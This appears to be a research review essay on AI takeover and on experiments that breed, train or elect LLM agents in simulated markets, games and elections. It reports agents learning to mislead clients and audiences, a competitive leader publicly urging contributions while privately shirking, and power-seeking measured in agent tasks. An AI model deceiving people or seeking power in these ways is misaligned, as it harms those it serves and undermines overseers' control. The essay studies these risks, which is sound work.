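Tom Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover depends less on evolution. He expects an AI of roughly human ability to be kinder and more honest than a randomly chosen person, because developers reward AI systems for such behavior, while human evolution often favored selfishness when people could get away with it. But people vary greatly in how moral they are, and Davidson thinks anyone who seized control of the world would probably be self-obsessed and high in the dark traits. He allows that some such people behave badly only to get ahead and might become less harmful once they had everything they wanted.

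An AI that seized power would also be worse than the average AI. But Davidson thinks the takeover would mainly be evidence that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, and weaker evidence about its other values. It might still care about human welfare and have no interest in revenge or cruelty. This argument assumes that developers can give an AI good values even if they fail to make it accept human control. If the same flaw in training undermines both goals, an AI that takes over could have terrible values.

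Davidson also compares differences among existing people with what is mostly his own uncertainty about the values a future AI system will have. That uncertainty is so wide that he thinks an AI that took over could have worse values than a human dictator, even if AIs are better on average. He still leans toward preferring the AI. One reader of the same arguments thought human takeover would probably be better, and another objected that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their developers never intended.

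Davidson is less optimistic about AI systems that get most of their training from automated tasks. Software can score whether a program works or a project finishes on time much more easily than whether the agent treated anyone well. He expects AIs for counseling or teaching to get a lot of training in kindness, and those for logistics, engineering or research to get less. AI populations would then vary in how much they had been trained to be kind, and a company that chose an agent to direct the others based on finished projects would probably choose one trained mostly for results. Davidson suggests training such agents in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and grading them partly on how they treat people.

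## Experiments on selection and leadership among AI agents

Hendrycks and his critics have argued about selection among AI systems mostly without experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bred agents in simulated markets. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

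Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for errors but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents didn't know the payment rules or how well they had done, so they couldn't use either to plan.

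The table shows averages over ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the runs without selection, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. Accuracy still rose to 67%. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs. Alternatively, a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, and elaborate prompts may produce more careful work. If so, up to half of the improvement in the market with fines did not come from the fines. This can't explain the collapse to 10%, because accuracy rose in the runs without selection.

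The collapse is the more interesting result because that market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. An agent that wrote 312 tokens per answer lost 212 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, so the survivors were mostly agents with prompts like "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

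The experiment confirms that selection for one trait can change another that nobody selected for, even when people set all the rules. But the markets selected for accuracy or brevity, not power-seeking, and power would have been useless to these agents because they couldn't communicate, trade or take anything from one another. The selection claim follows only if power-seeking correlates with something customers pay for, as accuracy did with token use. Customers would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, but they could more easily miss an agent's extra permissions.

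### Aggressive strategies in a repeated game

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) selected on a trait closer to power-seeking. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Twelve simulated agents, each with one of the three attitudes, played matches of 1,000 rounds. The simulation copied high earners more often than low earners until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

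When four agents started with each attitude, aggressive agents would have taken over in a third of the runs by chance. They took over in 2% to 27%, depending on the model and how the researcher worded the request for strategies. An aggressive player can exploit a cooperative one for a round or two, but then faces retaliation for the rest of the match. Human narcissists similarly lose their advantage in groups that keep meeting.

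Aggressive strategies did better when 10% of moves were flipped at random, taking over in 14% to 40% of runs, probably because accidental betrayals set off feuds among cooperative players. The highest takeover rate in the study was 77%, for strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but eight of the 12 agents in those runs were aggressive from the start, so chance alone would have given 67%. The models also wrote stronger aggressive strategies when they criticized and revised their first attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, revision raised the share of runs won by aggressive strategies from 2% to 23%, with equal starting numbers and no random flips.

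Suzuki and Arita (2023) had selected on personality more directly in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. Their agents inherited a personality description in words, and a language model worked out how someone with that personality would play. The model also changed each inherited description slightly, making it more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperative and selfish personalities each invaded the population repeatedly. Neither study included a way for players to gain authority over others, so a player who wanted control could not pursue it.

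### Agents that learn to mislead

Competition can also change agents without anyone removing or copying them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had accurate information about its skills, costs and schedule, but the client had only what the bidders wrote. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared every claim with the facts. After a session, a bidder reviewed the transcript and rewrote its instructions.

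The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the range across models when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Ying and colleagues concluded that deception wins. All six models did become more deceptive, but they had misled the client in most sessions from the beginning. They may have won more contracts because they learned to write better bids in general. Agents that the researchers steered toward honesty also won often, and Gemini won every contract this way. (Honesty is relative here. The auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini, compared with about four from agents that revised freely, although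 Gemini's were concentrated in fewer turns.)

Deceptive strategies seemed to transfer better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every contract after guidance toward deception, while Qwen won only 67% after guidance toward honesty, a difference of three scenarios. Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the experiment can't show where repeated revision would lead.

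These bidders resemble Jackall's managers, who remade themselves to suit their companies. If every agent learns the same habit, a client who picks the best bid has little variation to select from. The agents still become more dishonest, but through learning rather than the selection of a dishonest minority.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves instead of their instructions, by training two small open-weight models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version. GPT-4o checked new texts for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results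 for the variant with audience comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

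Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. In the clearest case, Qwen's posts became almost three times as likely to mislead and also gained the most popularity. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Audiences apparently reward some dishonesty, but Llama's posts became more popular while becoming less misleading, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

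Real people partly agreed with the simulated audience, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Both experiments are more relevant to Machiavellianism than to power-seeking in general. A model that makes up a claim about a silicone watch case to please shoppers gains no control over anyone, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would use such control if it had it.

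### Whom AI voters elect

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied elections among AI agents. Groups of eight harvested a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, which grew back after each harvest unless they took too much. Four of the agents were candidates for leader. In the mixed groups, each candidate had a different assigned attitude:

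- Competitive candidates wanted to do well at the others' expense.
- Individualistic candidates cared mainly about their own catch.
- Prosocial candidates wanted the whole group to do well.
- Altruistic candidates put the group first even at a cost to themselves.

Before each harvest, the candidates wrote plans and the other four agents voted. The winner's plan guided the harvest, but each agent chose its own catch in private and could ignore the plan.

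Candidates who cared about the group won most often. In mixed groups they received three to four votes per election, while competitive candidates often received none. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose voters sometimes favored individualists, particularly when the instructions allowed agents to lie.

This is evidence against the claim that contests favor power-seekers, but the candidates may have been too easy to tell apart. If a model assigned a competitive character writes a visibly greedy plan, voters can reject the candidate on the plan alone. An ambitious human candidate would copy the altruist's promises and break them later. The Gemini exception suggests that selfish candidates might do better if they were more willing or able to hide their aims.

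Selfish candidates also kept some influence after losing. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often other agents mentioned each candidate or invited it to speak. In mixed groups, prosocial candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4. The difference was not statistically significant, but each setting had only ten runs. In groups with more selfish candidates, individualists scored higher than prosocial candidates on a measure that gives extra weight to mentions by influential agents.

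Leadership strongly affected how long groups lasted. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups lasted an average of 5.8 of the six possible harvests under a permanent prosocial leader, 4.5 with elections, 1.9 without a leader, and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. The competitive leader took about 35 units per harvest, although a group of eight could safely take only about 50 in total. Elections therefore protected groups from the worst leaders, but groups that already had a good leader did better without elections.

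### Selfish leaders on Mars

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) reports that groups of AI players survived less often the more altruistic their leader was. Each group of five played Port of Mars, a game in which settlers divide their time between earning points for themselves and maintaining shared infrastructure. If the infrastructure fails, everyone loses. The researchers gave the players attitudes ranging from mildly competitive to altruistic and appointed one of them leader.

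Slumbers and colleagues attribute this to what leaders asked of others. One competitive leader told the group, "Remember, the Port's health comes first," while privately planning to contribute very little. Altruistic players already contributed nearly as much as they could, so making one of them leader added little.

This result conflicts less with the lake experiment than it seems to, because every Mars group contained the same five characters no matter who led. Appointing the most selfish one didn't make the group any greedier and only gave that player more reason to urge the others to work. In the lake experiment, a permanent competitive leader added an extra greedy harvester to the group. When Slumbers and colleagues tested Mars groups that were more selfish overall, those groups did worse.

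The studies also differed in that the lake voters chose their leaders and the Mars players did not. An operator who promoted Mars leaders based on how often their groups survived would pick the selfish ones. Promoting players by their own scores would also favor selfish ones, because the most competitive player averaged 10 points and the most altruistic averaged 4. AI voters may reject selfish candidates, but a company is more likely than the voters to choose which agent directs the others, and will probably base the choice on results.

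### Influence without assigned attitudes

Some agents gain influence without an election or an appointment. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 agents lived in a simulated village for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to one of two families, and six had no relatives. They discussed how to divide the work, and each then decided for itself what to do. The agents that made the most proposals gained the most authority. Authority did not clearly depend on how intensely agents communicated or how well off they had become.

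This resembles the human studies in which assertive people emerge as leaders. But Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals, so an agent that proposed nothing would score zero. Part of the relation therefore comes from the measure itself, as with the narcissism questionnaire on which people report whether others see them as natural leaders.

Group membership can also affect who gets support. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from several model families tried to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. A group succeeded if at least three-quarters of its members agreed on one candidate within 20 rounds. The leader received no powers, and no agent had anything to gain from electing its own kind.

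In some runs, Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents labels showing each member's model family. The agents then mostly split into factions by family. On a scale from 0 (no match between factions and families) to 1 (a perfect match), groups with labels scored between 0.24 and 0.53, while groups without labels scored at most 0.08. Elections took about 40% more rounds with labels, and labeled groups of 12 or 25 agents succeeded about 15% less often. When the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colors, the factions followed the false labels or the colors.

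This game can't show whether power-seekers win elections, because a family label isn't a personality. It does suggest that an arbitrary label might decide them. If agents support whoever shares their label, personality has less effect on who wins, and the correlation in the selection formula falls. But a Machiavellian agent that understood this could present itself as the champion of the largest faction.

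### How much an assigned character can show

Giving an agent a selfish character doesn't show that agents would differ this way on their own. The Mars study's comparison with people illustrates the problem. Human players with four different worldviews had contributed almost the same amount to the shared infrastructure, between 47.5 and 52.5 units on average. AI players instructed to hold those worldviews contributed between 13 and 34. Modest differences in outlook apparently led to large differences in the models' behavior.

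Assigned characters are still relevant to real deployments because users give agents different instructions. A trader who tells his agent to win at any cost, for example, is assigning it a character. But we can't learn from these experiments how many users will do that, or whether training leads some agents to seek control without being told to.

The contests were also as small as laboratory contests among people. If power-seeking correlates 0.1 with winning, a leader chosen from four candidates would on average be only about 0.1 standard deviations more power-seeking than the average candidate, a difference too small to detect in ten elections.

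Simple tasks leave out much of what makes power useful. None of the leaders in the lake or Mars experiments could fire a rival, cut off its computing power or decide which agents got copied. A power-seeking agent in a company might gain by doing any of these. Many of the models were also old. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and may be much better at hiding a selfish aim from voters.

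### An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes AI agents compete for authority and checks whether the winners were already more power-seeking than the losers. Such an experiment is feasible, but it would first need a way to measure power-seeking before the contest. *SysAdmin* (2026), which tested how often leading models sought power during tasks, offers a possible one. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 runs, or 1.82%. Human checkers confirmed 40 of these, which lowers the rate to about 1.4%.

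At such low rates, each agent would need a long test. In 1,000 tasks, an agent with a rate of 1.4% would seek power about 14 times, and one with twice that rate about 28 times. That difference is usually enough to tell them apart. The agents should differ in training and not only in their instructions, since a selfish character written by the researchers would repeat the problems of the lake elections.

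Groups of ten agents could then work on projects in an isolated computer environment for several simulated weeks. They could ask for money, data and the right to direct one another. At the end, one agent from each group would be promoted. In some groups, people who had seen only the agents' reports and finished work would choose the agent. In others, the choice would be made by lottery. In the rest, the people choosing would also see a complete log of every agent's actions.

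The selection formula can be used to estimate how many contests the experiment would need. The best of ten agents is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on whatever the contest rewards. If power-seeking correlates 0.3 with success, winners would average about 0.46 standard deviations above their groups on the earlier test, and about 35 contests would give a good chance of detecting this difference. If the correlation is only 0.1, the experiment would need about 300 contests, and more if the test is unreliable.

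Skill could make the results misleading, because capable agents may both do better work and find more opportunities to gain power. Researchers should measure skill separately and compare equally skilled agents. They should also include some projects where extra access helps and some where it doesn't. If power-seekers win only when extra access helps, they probably win because of the access they acquire.

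A second personality test after promotion would show whether holding authority changes an agent. Researchers could test agents promoted by lottery with their memory of the job intact and again with it erased, which is impossible with human leaders. To study evolution as well as promotion, they could let the promoted agents' training and instructions shape the next set of agents for several generations, alongside a population copied at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

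Hendrycks would presumably expect the winners to be more power-seeking wherever extra access helps, and the trait to grow with each generation. Boudry and Friederich would expect it to shrink if the people choosing can recognize power-seeking and don't want it. The groups with complete logs would test whether seeing what agents did is enough to stop people from promoting power-seekers, or whether people promote them anyway because they finish their projects.
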